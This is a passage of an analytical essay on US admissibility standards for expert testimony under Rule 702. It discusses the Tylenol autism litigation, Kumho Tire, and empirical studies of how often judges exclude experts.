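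Rule 702's wording sets a higher standard than Rule 104(b), which applies when the relevance of evidence depends on some other fact. Under Rule 104(b), the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find that fact. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an expert applied a method reliably, but that a reasonable jury could find that the expert did. The jury would hear the expert under Rule 104(b)'s standard but not under Rule 702.

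### The Tylenol experts

The most prominent test of the amended rule so far concerns acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol. Some studies have linked its use in pregnancy to autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. The Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence repeatedly since 2014 but could not determine whether the drug is the cause. In 2021 thirteen scientists, with 78 cosigners, urged pregnant women to use it cautiously but did not conclude that it causes either condition. Other scientists replied that the evidence was too weak even for that advice, and families began suing within months.

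The cases went to a single judge, Denise Cote in New York. The parties agreed to begin with general causation, which is whether the drug can cause these conditions at all. In December 2023 Cote excluded all five of the plaintiffs' experts, although she considered them eminently qualified. About 550 cases ended as a result, according to Faegre Drinker's *Plaintiffs’ Second Bite at the General Causation Apple*. In July 2024 she excluded a sixth expert, whom a group of later plaintiffs had hired.

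In *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), decided on July 13, the Second Circuit restored three of the experts, upheld the exclusion of two, and sent the ruling on the sixth back to Cote. Judge Guido Calabresi, writing for the three-judge panel, said it was not deciding whether acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD. The decision revived more than 500 lawsuits, as Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026) reported.

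The plaintiffs' main expert was Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist and dean of Harvard's school of public health. He used the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. They include how strong the association is, whether studies agree, whether higher doses go with more disease, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. No formula combines them, so the expert has to use judgment.

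Baccarelli analyzed autism and ADHD together and included studies of symptoms as well as diagnoses. Cote thought this hid the weakness of the evidence on autism. The panel answered that epidemiologists often analyze related conditions together, and that Johnson & Johnson's own scientists had done so in an internal review of the drug. This is a strong reply, since the company's scientists were not working for the plaintiffs. Cote also objected that none of the studies recorded the doses women took. The studies did record days of use, and the panel noted that other researchers had drawn conclusions about dose from the same data.

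Most of the studies put the relative risk between 1 and 2. One analysis combining six studies put it at 1.19 for autism, though only one of the six had a statistically significant result. By the formula from the Bendectin litigation, that means the drug accounts for about 16 percent of autism cases among exposed children. A plaintiff relying on that figure would fail Kozinski's doubled-risk test. But Kozinski used the test to decide whether a drug had caused particular children's injuries, a question the Tylenol parties had left for later. A small relative risk can still reflect a real effect, and Baccarelli pointed out that epidemiologists accept similarly small ones for secondhand smoke and lung cancer.

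The hardest question was whether genes explain the association. Both conditions are highly heritable, and mothers who take more painkillers might differ genetically from those who take fewer. Researchers can test this by comparing siblings, who share many of their genes. In one such study, from 2013, the association with ADHD symptoms remained. In a 2021 study of the same population, which used diagnoses instead of symptoms, it disappeared. Cote wrote that Baccarelli had not explained why he treated the two studies differently. According to the panel, he had explained it by arguing that sibling comparisons understate real effects because they also cancel out genes through which the drug might act. The 2021 paper includes a caveat that its estimates might be too low. Baccarelli concluded that it was unclear whether either study gave meaningful evidence about genes.

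The panel was right that this is not cherry-picking, which means ignoring contrary data or dismissing it without a good reason. But if the sibling studies reveal little about genes, they do not rule genes out, and the plaintiffs have the burden of proof. Baccarelli also cited a study that measured the drug in newborns' first stool and found a relative risk of 2.43 for ADHD, which he thought too large for uncontrolled factors to be a likely explanation. That study did not control for genetics, however, and its margin of error ran from 1.41 to 4.21.

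The panel was also generous to Brandon Pearson, a toxicologist who testified about animal studies. The drug made some animals more active and others less, and Pearson argued that a change in either direction could show that it disrupts brain development. The panel admitted that this argument seems counterintuitive but accepted it. His claim is still testable, since the animals might not have changed at all, but it is easier to satisfy than a prediction of hyperactivity. In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court let a trial judge reject mouse studies partly because the mice had the wrong kind of tumor. Pearson's animal evidence did not need to be as strong, though, because he offered it only to support studies of people.

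The rulings against the other two experts illustrate the analytical gap. Stan Louie, a professor of clinical pharmacy, testified that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days doubles the risk of both conditions. Two of his three main studies did not cover autism, and the third did not measure diagnoses. The doubling was also an average over women who took the drug for anywhere from 28 days to a whole pregnancy. Suppose half of them took it for 30 days with no extra risk and half took it for 200 days with triple the risk. The average risk would be double, even though 28 days of use added no risk. Robert Cabrera, a geneticist, found that all but one of the Bradford Hill criteria favored causation, but did not explain how much weight he gave each. A juror who rejected one of his findings could not tell whether his conclusion still held.

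### Junk science or unproven reliability

Calabresi wrote that a judge's role is to shield the jury from testimony "outside the boundaries of ordinary scientific discourse", which he called "junk science". David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, objected in Reason that nothing in Rule 702 limits exclusion to junk science. He wrote that much unreliable testimony is better than junk but still fails the rule's requirements. He did not claim to know whether Cote was right about the experts.

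Bernstein is right about the text, because a proponent who must show that testimony is reliable has to do more than show that it isn't junk. But the panel did not consistently follow what it wrote. Louie and Cabrera were qualified scientists using recognized kinds of evidence, and the panel still upheld their exclusion. In a footnote, Calabresi wrote that judges must take a "hard look" at how experts apply their methods without deciding whether they are persuasive, and conceded that this is "easier said than done".

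Bernstein also complained that the panel claimed to defer to Cote but in practice decided the matter afresh. There is some evidence for this. The panel deferred to Cote on Cabrera, even though the plaintiffs had shown that scientists do not always regard explicit weighting of the Bradford Hill criteria as mandatory. On Baccarelli, however, it worked through her reading of individual studies and rejected much of it. The best defense of the panel is that applying the wrong legal test is an abuse of discretion, and the panel thought Cote had asked whether Baccarelli was right instead of whether his work was reliable. Bernstein's remaining complaint, that the panel relied on cases older than the amendments, is less persuasive, because the panel quoted the amended rule and discussed the 2023 change.

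The Drug and Device Law Blog's *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026), written from the defense side, puts more emphasis on the burden of proof. It suggests that a ruling can often be predicted from whether the court mentions the proponent's burden. Calabresi did mention it, but he also faulted Cote more than once for citing no scientific authority for her objections to Baccarelli. A judge does not need authority to find that a proponent has failed to prove something, but Baccarelli had supplied authority for his approach, and a judge who rejects it should have a reason.

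Tylenol's maker, Kenvue, asked the Second Circuit to rehear the case. Hollingsworth LLP (2026), a law firm that planned to file a brief in support, argued that the panel had bypassed the rigorous evaluation that Rule 702 requires. By mid-October 2026 the court had denied the request, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*.

The disagreement is harder to settle because "reliable" has no clear meaning while scientists are still divided. Reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so a judge can think an expert is probably wrong and still admit the testimony. But if competent epidemiologists apply the same criteria to the same studies and split evenly between opposite answers, half of them are wrong, and a judge could fairly say that nobody has shown the method to be reliable on that question. A judge who always reasoned this way would exclude the plaintiff's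 expert in every open controversy, and the defendant would win without a trial. If the judge admits both sides' experts, the plaintiff still loses when the jurors find the evidence evenly balanced. How much that protects a defendant depends on whether jurors can follow an argument about sibling studies.

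## Kumho Tire and expertise that rests on experience

The experts in the Bendectin, PCB and Tylenol cases relied on research, so a judge could compare the studies' findings with the experts' conclusions. Many experts have no studies to cite. *A Preliminary Taxonomy* (2003), a law review article on expert evidence, gives the examples of a doctor's diagnosis and a tire safety expert's analysis, which rest on "experience, tacit knowledge, even hunch". A witness like this may be right nearly every time and still be unable to explain how. In 1999, in a case about a worn-out tire, the Supreme Court considered what a judge should do with such a witness.

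### The Carmichaels' tire

Patrick Carmichael was driving his family in a minivan on July 6, 1993, when a rear tire blew out. One passenger died and others were severely injured. The family sued the tire's maker and distributor, and to win they had to show that the tire was defective. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999), the tire dated from 1988 and was already on the van when the Carmichaels bought the van used in March 1993. They had driven about 7,000 miles since then. The tread had worn down from 11/32 of an inch when new to 3/32 in some places and nothing in others, and the tire had at least two badly repaired punctures.

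The family's first expert, George Edwards, examined the tire and blamed a defect, but he became too ill to testify, so his employee Dennis Carlson took over. Carlson had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had spent ten years at Michelin, mostly in tire testing. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Carmichael v. Samyang Tire, Inc* (Birch, 1997), Carlson read Edwards's file, agreed with him, and first looked at the tire itself about an hour before the defendants' lawyers questioned him under oath.

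Nobody disputed that the tread had separated from the body of the tire and that this caused the blowout. The dispute was over why it had separated. Carlson reasoned by elimination. If the cause is not a defect, he said, it is ordinarily overdeflection: the driver underinflates or overloads the tire, and the resulting heat breaks the chemical bond that holds the tread on. A tire damaged in this way should show signs of it, and he looked for four:

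- more wear on the tread's shoulders, or outer edges, than in its center
- a groove where the bead, the tire's wire-reinforced inner edge, has pressed too hard against the wheel
- discoloration or other deterioration of the sidewalls
- marks on the flange of the wheel rim

If he found fewer than two of these, and had no reason to suspect a rarer cause, he concluded that the tire was defective.

On the Carmichaels' tire he found some evidence of all four. He also found the punctures, which can cause the same kind of heat. He testified that none of these signs was significant. The extra shoulder wear, for example, was mainly on one shoulder, and he said overdeflection would have worn both. Having discounted the other causes, he concluded that the tire had a defect.

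Carlson's rule of two signs out of four was less objective than it sounds, because the result depended on what counted as significant and only he could say what did. When lawyers asked how he could tell an overdeflected tire from one that merely looked overdeflected, he repeatedly mentioned the "subjectiveness" of his analysis. *Kumho Tire and Expert Reliability* (Denbeaux and Risinger, 2003) compares his method to a cookbook that tells the cook to add "a significant amount" of certain ingredients. A diner would need a reason to trust both the recipe and the cook's judgment.

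Carlson's own testimony gave the judge reasons to doubt both. He said that most tires have some bead groove, and that he would ideally look at many similar tires to know whether a groove was abnormal, but he had not done so. In an earlier signed report, he had ruled out overdeflection because the marks on the rim were normal, without relying on the two-of-four rule. The opposing expert had also measured the tread and apparently found more wear along both shoulders than in the center, the pattern Carlson said overdeflection would produce.

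Carlson also could not say whether the tire had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Supreme Court thought a judge could reasonably wonder how an inspection too imprecise to tell those mileages apart could be precise enough to interpret tiny differences in wear. This is less damaging than it sounds, because tread wear also depends on how and where people drive. A bald tire may therefore reveal little about its mileage, and Carlson only needed to compare parts of the same tire. His admission about bead grooves is harder to excuse because it concerned one of his own four signs.

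### The beekeeper and the perfume tester

The trial judge considered testing, peer review, error rates and general acceptance, found that none of them favored Carlson, excluded his testimony, and granted summary judgment. When the family argued that this approach was too rigid, the judge agreed that the four factors were only examples but found nothing else in Carlson's favor.

The appeals court reversed because it thought Daubert applied only to scientific testimony. Judge Birch borrowed a comparison from an earlier case. An aeronautical engineer could explain how a bumblebee flies from general principles, even if he had never seen one. A beekeeper with no scientific training could testify that bumblebees always take off into the wind, because he had watched so many of them. Birch compared Carlson to the beekeeper. He found some of the criticisms of Carlson "potentially troubling" but left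 the question of reliability to the trial judge, who was to decide it without the Daubert factors. He added that many of the same criticisms might apply to the defendants' own tire expert, who had relied on the same marks.

Other federal appeals courts had split on whether to apply Daubert to all experts. The Manhattan Institute's *Joiner, Scheffer and Kumho* (1998), a brief in favor of strict screening, counted five that did and four that did not.

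All nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected Birch's distinction. Justice Breyer wrote that Rule 702 covers "technical" and "other specialized" knowledge as well as scientific knowledge, and that the reliability requirement comes from the word "knowledge". The rules also allow every expert, scientist or not, to give opinions about things the expert never saw, on the assumption that those opinions have a reliable basis. Since engineering rests on science, judges could not have drawn a clear line between the two. An exemption would also have been easy to exploit. A witness could present an engineering degree to the jury and then cite experience when asked for test results, which is roughly what Denbeaux and Risinger accuse Carlson of doing.

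Breyer then made the Daubert factors optional. A trial judge should use them where they are reasonable measures of reliability, and an appeals court must defer to the judge's choice of how to test an expert, just as *Joiner* requires it to defer to the result. Breyer added that some of the factors could help even when testimony rests on experience. A judge might ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced wrong answers, or whether others in the field would accept the way a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff prepares.

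One could also test the perfume tester directly by giving him unlabeled samples. Someone guessing among 140 odors will be right about once in 140 tries, so a tester who correctly names 18 of 20 samples has the skill he claims. Nobody needs a theory of smell to run this test or understand the result. The beekeeper's claim is just as easy to check with a weather vane and a tally of which way the bees fly.

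### The same rigor as in ordinary work

Breyer also gave judges a general standard. An expert must use in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field use in their work. He noted that nobody had argued Carlson would have reported to Michelin, if he still worked there, that a similar tire was defective on the same grounds. It helps to ask what an expert would tell an employer, because an employer who acts on a careless report may lose money and will want to know why.

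The rigor standard works less well when the field itself is careless, because an astrologer can be as rigorous in court as in the consulting room. Breyer said that general acceptance does not help show reliability in a discipline such as astrology or necromancy, and Denbeaux and Risinger point out that the rigor standard has the same weakness. A field's standards can also be too strict for a court's purposes. Denbeaux and Risinger imagine toxicologists who ignore any association with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a coincidence. If a judge adopted that standard, the jury would never hear evidence that might be good enough for a civil case, in which the plaintiff has to show only that something is more likely than not.

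Some experts also have no ordinary practice to compare with their testimony. Carlson had left Michelin in 1987 and had been a tire failure consultant since then, so the Court had to imagine him still working at Michelin.

Eight justices upheld his exclusion, while Justice Stevens would have let the appeals court study the record first. Breyer accepted that qualified experts can often identify tire abuse by sight and touch. The judge had to decide only whether Carlson could do so with this tire, given its age, wear and marks. The record did not show that anyone else in the industry used the two-of-four rule or normally drew such fine distinctions. Engineers had studied tire failure, and a 1997 conference paper discussed grooving and rim marks as indicators of overdeflection, but nobody cited any research that validated Carlson's approach.

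### Whether the factors should be fixed

The objection to optional factors is that a judge can skip whichever one an expert would fail. An appeals court that defers to the judge may then let untested craft knowledge through. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, tried to forestall this in a short separate opinion. He wrote that judges do not have discretion to do the screening inadequately, and that failing to apply a particular factor may sometimes be an abuse of discretion. The worry was realistic. Denbeaux and Risinger report that after *Kumho* some courts continued to admit handwriting examiners for the prosecution, although those examiners, like Carlson, do not ordinarily find out whether they were right. (Later studies measured how accurate such examiners are.)

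However, fixed factors would exclude competent experts whose questions no researcher has had a reason to study. Breyer made this point about peer review. The National Academies cite a later case, *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline*, in which an appeals court faulted a trial judge for giving too much weight to the lack of publications, since rare diseases may not prompt any. They also discuss *United States v. Protho*, in which an engineer with nearly three decades at Ford identified the make, model and year of a kidnapper's vehicle from surveillance video, though no journal is likely to publish a study of his ability to do this.

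But the defense could easily test him with footage of cars whose make and year it already knows. Peer review and general acceptance depend on other people having taken an interest in a method, while an error rate requires only that someone has counted the mistakes. A judge can therefore excuse an expert from publishing but still require him to show that he is usually right. Berger similarly suggested in the National Academies' previous edition that Daubert's emphasis on testability implied that an expert should not rely on experience alone when the conclusion can easily be tested.

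### What makes experience trustworthy

Denbeaux and Risinger propose two conditions for trusting an expert's experience when nobody has formally tested it, at least for testimony about a specific fact. Most results of the expert's ordinary work must be unmistakably right or wrong, and the expert must generally be unable to escape a penalty for the wrong ones. One of their examples is the chicken sexer, who separates male chicks from females and whose mistakes the farmer discovers when the chicks grow up. A person who works under these conditions can become very accurate without learning to explain the skill.

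In practice, an expert needs to have handled many cases like the one in court and to have learned the right answer soon enough to correct bad habits. A judge also needs a record of the expert's hits and misses, because people remember their successes better than their failures. Denbeaux and Risinger add an "astrology test", under which a judge should ignore any credential that an astrologer could equally claim, such as long practice, professional publications or colleagues who agree.

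Carlson had seen many tires, but after he called one defective, he had no way to learn whether he was right. Even a jury verdict in his favor would have shown only that he had persuaded the jury. The best argument for his expertise is his years at Michelin, since an engineer who tests tires can know how each one was treated before it failed. But he did not claim that his rule was based on data from that work.

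Someone could have collected the data. Denbeaux and Risinger suggest running tires to failure on machines fitted with meters. An examiner could then sort the failed tires without knowing their histories. Even a good score might not be enough, because Carlson's method was to infer a defect from the absence of abuse. Suppose that 1,000 old tires came apart, 900 from abuse and 100 from a defect, and that the two-of-four rule catches 90 percent of the abused ones. The examiner will call the other 90 abused tires defective, along with at most 100 that really are. At most, slightly more than half of the tires he calls defective will be defective, which barely meets the civil standard of proof. Nobody had measured how often Carlson's rule catches abuse, or how often the tires it labels defective really are.

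The test would also have to resemble the conditions in which the expert works. People tend to find the answer they expect, especially when they want their side to win. Carlson had read his employer's conclusion before he saw the tire, and he knew who was paying for his opinion. A good score on tires whose histories were hidden from him would not show that he could judge as accurately under those pressures.

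Kumho argued that nobody could tell a defect from accumulated misuse in a tire like this one. If that was true, excluding Carlson's testimony was correct, but a manufacturer could then avoid paying for a defective tire if the tire lasted long enough before failing. The plaintiffs bore that risk because they had the burden of proof.

### Recent rulings

Courts still see experts like Carlson. Thapar (2025) wrote an appeals court's opinion in *Zachary Martin v. Polaris Inc*. Martin lost part of his arm when an off-road vehicle tipped over. Before the accident, the vehicle had been fitted with a lower roll cage, lower seats and bigger wheels. Martin's expert, Tyler Kress, reported that the vehicle had been defective when Polaris sold it, but he had not inspected it. He suggested nets, wrist straps and other safety features without testing any of them. Thapar wrote that Kress's method amounted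 to "Trust me, I analyzed it."

Thapar accepted that Kress might be well qualified, but held that experience was not enough. Quoting the committee note to the 2000 amendment, he wrote that experts who rely on experience must explain how it leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it to the facts. This requirement screens out experts who have not done the work, but it is a weaker check on those who have. A fluent witness can explain a bad method, as Carlson did at length, and people with a reliable skill, such as chicken sexers, may be unable to explain how they do it.

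In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that had ended the Daubert case thirty years earlier, upheld the exclusion of a physician's testimony in *Engilis v. Monsanto*. The physician, Andrew Schneider, had identified the cause of the plaintiff's leukemia by ruling out alternatives, which is an established technique. One of those alternatives was obesity. According to LexBlog, Schneider had not examined the plaintiff and conceded that he could not say whether the plaintiff was obese. He maintained that, in his clinical experience, obesity does not contribute to this cancer, although some published research reports an association.

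Clinical experience is poor evidence for a claim like that. A doctor who misdiagnoses leukemia may soon learn of the mistake from a laboratory test, but can't observe whether a patient would have developed the disease at a lower weight. Suppose that 40 percent of adults are obese and that obesity raises the risk of this leukemia by a quarter. Among 100 patients with the disease, about 45 would be obese, compared with 40 if obesity had no effect. Chance alone often changes the count by that much, so a careful doctor could treat all 100 without noticing the effect.

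The two courts reached the same result, although Thapar agreed with Martin that rejecting an expert is the exception and the Ninth Circuit held that there is no presumption in favor of admission.

Judges admit experts on professional practice. Mealey's (2026), a digest of rulings on experts, reports that in September a federal judge in Texas allowed a human resources expert to testify about best practices. The plaintiff says her employer fired her for reporting racial discrimination. Denbeaux and Risinger accept weaker support for expertise on questions with no single right answer, such as the value of land, and good personnel practice seems to be another such question. An employer that disagrees with the expert can call managers from other companies to describe what they do.

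## Counts of rulings: exclusion rates and summary judgment

The Supreme Court and the rules committee told judges to screen experts more carefully. To find out whether judges did so, researchers have counted the experts excluded in large numbers of rulings.

### Federal civil cases before and after Daubert

In an early count for the think tank RAND, *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, Dixon and Gill (2002) sampled federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999 to see how judges, plaintiffs and defendants had responded to *Daubert*. Jurs (2015) reports some of their figures in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*. The likelihood that an expert's reliability would come up was between 68 and 71 percent in the four years before the decision, and between 76 and 89 percent in the four years after it.

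Judges also found a larger share of the evidence unreliable and excluded a larger share of it, but both shares later fell. Dixon and Gill inferred from the decline that both sides had begun to offer more credible experts, according to Badertscher's news agency report on the study, *Judges exclude expert testimony*. Dixon told Badertscher it was unclear whether the tighter screening had improved matters in the courtroom, or even whether *Daubert* had caused the tighter screening.

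These percentages describe written opinions, and a judge seldom writes an opinion about an expert nobody has challenged. Jurs surveyed 158 trial judges in six states, and two-thirds said lawyers challenge an expert's reliability in at most 5 percent of cases with experts. Most of the gap between the survey's figure and these percentages probably comes from what each study counted, though state and federal courts also differ.

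### How a stricter standard can leave the exclusion rate unchanged

Dixon and Gill's explanation for the later fall is plausible, but a less encouraging one would fit the same figures. Suppose lawyers challenge 200 experts a year, half of them unreliable, and judges exclude 50 percent of the unreliable experts and 10 percent of the reliable ones. Judges then exclude 50 + 10 = 60 experts, a rate of 30 percent.

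Now the standard tightens, and judges exclude 90 percent of unreliable experts and 15 percent of reliable ones. In the first year they exclude 105 of the 200 challenged experts, just over half. Lawyers then stop hiring experts they expect judges to exclude. A few years later, only 40 of the 200 challenged experts are unreliable. Judges exclude 36 of those and 24 of the 160 reliable ones, for a total of 60 again.

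The exclusion rate is back at 30 percent, although the standard is as strict as ever. Juries still hear 140 of the challenged experts, but only 4 of them are unreliable, down from 50. However, judges now exclude 24 reliable experts a year, up from 10.

Nobody could use exclusion rates alone to distinguish this history from one in which lawyers never changed their behavior and judges went back to their old habits. In that case too, the rate would rise from 30 percent to just over half and return to 30, but juries would again be hearing 50 unreliable experts a year.

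In general, if a share *u* of the challenged experts is unreliable, and judges exclude a share *s* of the unreliable experts and a share *f* of the reliable ones, the exclusion rate is

*us* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

A researcher who counts rulings learns this total but none of the three quantities in it. Learning those would require an independent way of knowing which experts were reliable.

The rate also depends on whom lawyers choose to challenge. ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, published a count of 286 challenges to economists in federal antitrust cases between 1993 and 2021. Judges excluded all or part of the testimony in 103 of them, or 36 percent. Exclusions rose over the period, but this may be only because lawyers filed more challenges, which peaked at 34 in 2017.

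### Criminal appeals

In criminal cases, researchers found no rise in exclusions, even a temporary one. Groscup, Penrod, Studebaker and colleagues examined 693 criminal appeals from 1988 to 1998, about five and a half years on either side of *Daubert*, in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2002). They used every federal appeal they found with a substantial discussion of whether to admit expert testimony, and a random sample of similar state appeals. Graduate students in law and psychology coded each opinion on more than 100 variables. States were free to keep the Frye test, so the researchers counted a state's cases as "after Daubert" only once that state had adopted the new standard.

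Trial judges admitted 75 percent of the experts before *Daubert* and 72 percent after it. The appeals courts approved 68 percent before and 72 percent after. Neither change was statistically significant.

However, a third of these experts were witnesses on police procedures, such as officers who explained how drug dealers operate. They made up nearly all of the technical experts, whom trial judges admitted about 90 percent of the time in both periods. Trial courts' admission rate for scientific experts dropped from 66 percent to 50 percent. This drop was not statistically significant either, but the sample had only 136 scientific experts, too few to distinguish a real drop of that size from chance. The finding of no change is therefore best supported for police witnesses, and until *Kumho Tire* in 1999 it was unclear whether *Daubert* applied to them.

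The opinions did change. The average discussion of general acceptance shrank from 79 words to 12, but judges wrote little about the other *Daubert* factors. Over the whole period, they averaged 15 words on peer review, 7 on error rates and 4 on falsifiability, out of roughly 1,160 words about the expert, counting the many opinions that never mention the factor. None of the four factors predicted whether the court would admit the expert once Groscup and colleagues took other considerations into account. The expert's qualifications did, as did the testimony's relevance, helpfulness and risk of prejudicing the jury.

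Groscup and colleagues also report that trial judges had admitted 96 percent of the prosecution's experts and 8 percent of the defense's. Most of this gap arises because prosecutors have only a limited right to appeal, so nearly all the appeals in the sample came from convicted defendants. A defendant has no reason to complain that the judge excluded a prosecution expert or admitted a defense expert. The sample would therefore consist mostly of admitted prosecution experts and excluded defense experts even if trial judges treated the two sides identically.

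### Civil defendants and criminal defendants

A count that includes trial court rulings avoids part of this problem. For *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), Risinger searched for every opinion that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and August 1999 and found nearly 1,600. He read all the criminal cases himself, and a research assistant classified a sample of half the civil ones. The table gives the share of challenges that succeeded.

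| Who challenged whose expert | Federal appeals courts | Federal trial courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defendant against plaintiff's expert | nearly two-thirds | nearly two-thirds | 40% |
| Civil plaintiff against defendant's expert | just over half | less than half | about 40% |
| Criminal defendant against government's expert | 6 of 67 | 1 of 12, in part | 50 of 211 |
| Government against criminal defendant's expert | 44 of 54 | 28 of 42 | about three-quarters |

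Even the criminal defendants' few successes were mostly small. Only one of the six federal appeals led the court to reverse a conviction because the government's method, a portable breath test used in a vehicular homicide case, was unreliable. In the partial success in a trial court, the judge let a handwriting examiner point out similarities between two documents but not say whether the same person had written both.

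One possible explanation is that the government's experts are better. Risinger concedes that his numbers can't rule this out, because criminal and civil cases involve different kinds of experts. Error-rate studies of forensic methods test this more directly. Another possible explanation is that convicted defendants object to everything, including sound evidence, because they have little to lose. But Risinger found only twelve federal trial court rulings on defense challenges in six years, so defendants don't seem to object indiscriminately, although many challenges never lead to a published opinion.

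The burden of proof does not explain the contrast, because prosecutors who offer experts bear it just as civil plaintiffs do. If the burden decided these disputes, prosecutors would lose them about as often as plaintiffs do.

Money may explain more, because a drug company can hire scientists to challenge a plaintiff's theory, while many criminal defendants have no expert at all. In two-thirds of the appeals that Groscup and colleagues studied, no expert had testified for the defendant. They also found no difference in how often courts admitted the disputed experts, whether the defendant had a public defender or a private lawyer. This is only weak evidence against money as an explanation, since a defendant who can pay a lawyer may still be unable to pay an expert.

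Civil litigants certainly made more use of *Daubert* than criminal litigants did. Risinger counted the federal trial court opinions that cited *Daubert* and those that had cited *Frye* in an equally long period just before. The count rose from 17 for *Frye* to 584 for *Daubert* in civil cases, and from 12 to 65 in criminal cases.

Judges may also trust government experts, or methods that courts have accepted for decades. Figures from state courts give this some support. Criminal defendants did better in those courts, winning about a quarter of their challenges. Many of their victories concerned DNA matching, an eye-movement test for drunkenness, and psychological "syndromes" said to show that someone had suffered abuse. DNA matching and the syndromes were fairly new to courtrooms, so judges were evidently willing to exclude government evidence that they were not long used to admitting.

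### How often exclusion ends a case

Berger noted in the National Academies' manual that losing an expert on a crucial issue usually ends a plaintiff's case, but we can't tell from this how often excluded experts were needed on a crucial issue.

Cooper (2015), in *Judicial Treatment of Daubert Motions*, studied 2,127 rulings on motions to exclude experts in 1,010 private civil cases in federal courts, nearly all from 2005 to 2013. Defendants filed 71 percent of the motions. They won at least part of what they asked for 50 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for plaintiffs. The gap was wider in torts, which are lawsuits over injuries and other wrongs (52 percent against 37), and slightly reversed in intellectual property cases. Some of the plaintiffs' motions may have been tactical. Mondaq (2016), in a commentary on these figures, suggests that a party expecting a challenge often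 challenges one of the other side's experts so that both sides face one.

Cooper also found that cases ended in summary judgment about as often when the judge granted a defendant's motion (18.9 percent) as when the judge denied it (18.5 percent). Some of those judgments went to plaintiffs. Defendants won summary judgment after about 16 percent of granted motions and 15 percent of denied ones. The results are similar for cases with only one motion.

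This is surprising after cases like *Joiner*, but it does not contradict them. Cooper's sample covers every kind of expert, including accountants and accident reconstructionists, and he counts a partial exclusion as a success for the party seeking exclusion. A plaintiff can still go to trial after losing an accountant's testimony or one paragraph of a doctor's report. A judge can also admit an expert and still grant summary judgment because the testimony, even if true, doesn't prove enough.

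Cooper also left out cases that settled before the judge ruled. If defendants' motions frighten plaintiffs into settling cheaply, most of that effect is missing from his figures. A count of rulings also gives little weight to the most consequential ones. Judge Cote's first decision on the Tylenol experts would count as five exclusions, though it ended about 550 cases.

Plaintiffs did better, however, when the defense lost an expert. Among cases that went to a decision, plaintiffs won 42 percent when the judge had granted their motion to exclude the expert and 29 percent when the judge had denied it. Among cases with a single motion, 71 percent settled when the plaintiff's motion succeeded and 59 percent when it failed. Cooper concludes that losing an expert makes a defendant more willing to settle. The evidence for this is thin, because in his statistical model a difference that large would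 arise by chance about one time in nine. A plaintiff with a strong case is also more likely both to face a weak defense expert and to win.

Cooper mainly recommends that judges rule sooner. The typical motion came 647 days after the start of the case, and judges took a median of 51 days to decide it once the lawyers had finished their briefs. Only 16 percent of motions involved a hearing. Cases were much less likely to settle when a motion stayed undecided for longer, which Cooper takes as a sign that a ruling helps the parties agree on what the case is worth. That may be right, but a case's complexity could also both delay the ruling and make the case harder to settle.

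The judges Jurs surveyed had granted summary judgment far more often than they had limited expert testimony. Of those who had ruled on an expert's reliability, 43 percent had never limited any testimony as a result, and only 7 percent had done so six or more times. Of those who had ruled on summary judgment, 44 percent had granted it in more than 20 cases. In these state courts, at least, most summary judgments must have had some cause other than the exclusion of an expert.

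### The same expert before different judges

Checking whether judges agree can tell us about the accuracy of their rulings even when we don't know which experts are reliable. Helland (2019), in *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts*, examined rulings on plaintiffs' scientific experts in a series of lawsuits where the same experts appeared more than once. The statistical model gives each expert a separate baseline, called a fixed effect, to control for everything about their testimony that stays the same from case to case, such as their training and usual method. After also controlling for differences in the law, Helland still found that a judge's ideology plays an important role in the decision to exclude.

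Suppose a toxicologist gives the same testimony to five judges of one political leaning and five of the other. The first group excludes her testimony four times and the second group twice. Her method can't explain the difference, because it was the same each time. In total, six judges excluded the testimony and four admitted it, so four were wrong if it was unreliable and six were wrong if it was reliable. Even someone who knows no toxicology can therefore tell that at least four of the ten rulings were mistaken.

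Real experts are less constant than this. They may prepare better for a later case, the plaintiffs' medical histories differ, and some defendants have better lawyers. A fixed effect doesn't remove these differences, but they would produce a false link with ideology only if they happened to correlate with the judges' politics. Appeals courts will not correct much of the disagreement, since under *Joiner* they can uphold two opposite rulings.

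CRA's *Patent damages* (2025) covers 1,314 decisions from 2015 to 2024 on experts who estimate damages in patent cases. CRA is a consulting firm that supplies expert witnesses. Five judges made about a third of the decisions, and their overall exclusion rate was similar to that of the other 232 judges. CRA takes this as a sign of consistency, but two groups can have the same average while the judges within each group disagree, and the judges were not ruling on the same experts.

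### Counts since the 2023 amendment

Lawyers for Civil Justice, a defense-side group that campaigned for the 2023 amendment, reviewed federal rulings from 2020 and sent the results to the rules committee. According to JD Supra's *The New Daubert Standard*, the review covered more than 1,000 opinions, and in 65 percent of them the judge did not cite the preponderance standard. The group's *LCJ Study of Rule 702 Decisions from 2020* (2021) adds that in about 6 percent, the judge cited both that standard and an incompatible presumption in favor of admission.

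The group had an obvious interest in finding a problem, but its finding is supported by a later count from law-firm lawyers, who have less at stake because they advise both sides. *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation* (Ta, Burns and Azih, 2025) compared written rulings on experts in patent cases from four busy federal districts, 55 from the year before the amendment took effect (2022) and 31 from the year after (2024). In three-quarters of the 2024 decisions, judges mentioned neither the proponent's burden nor the preponderance standard. All 14 decisions from the Eastern District of Texas that year still referred to the 2000 version of the rule. A judge who doesn't recite the standard may still apply it, so these figures do not show how many of the rulings were wrong.

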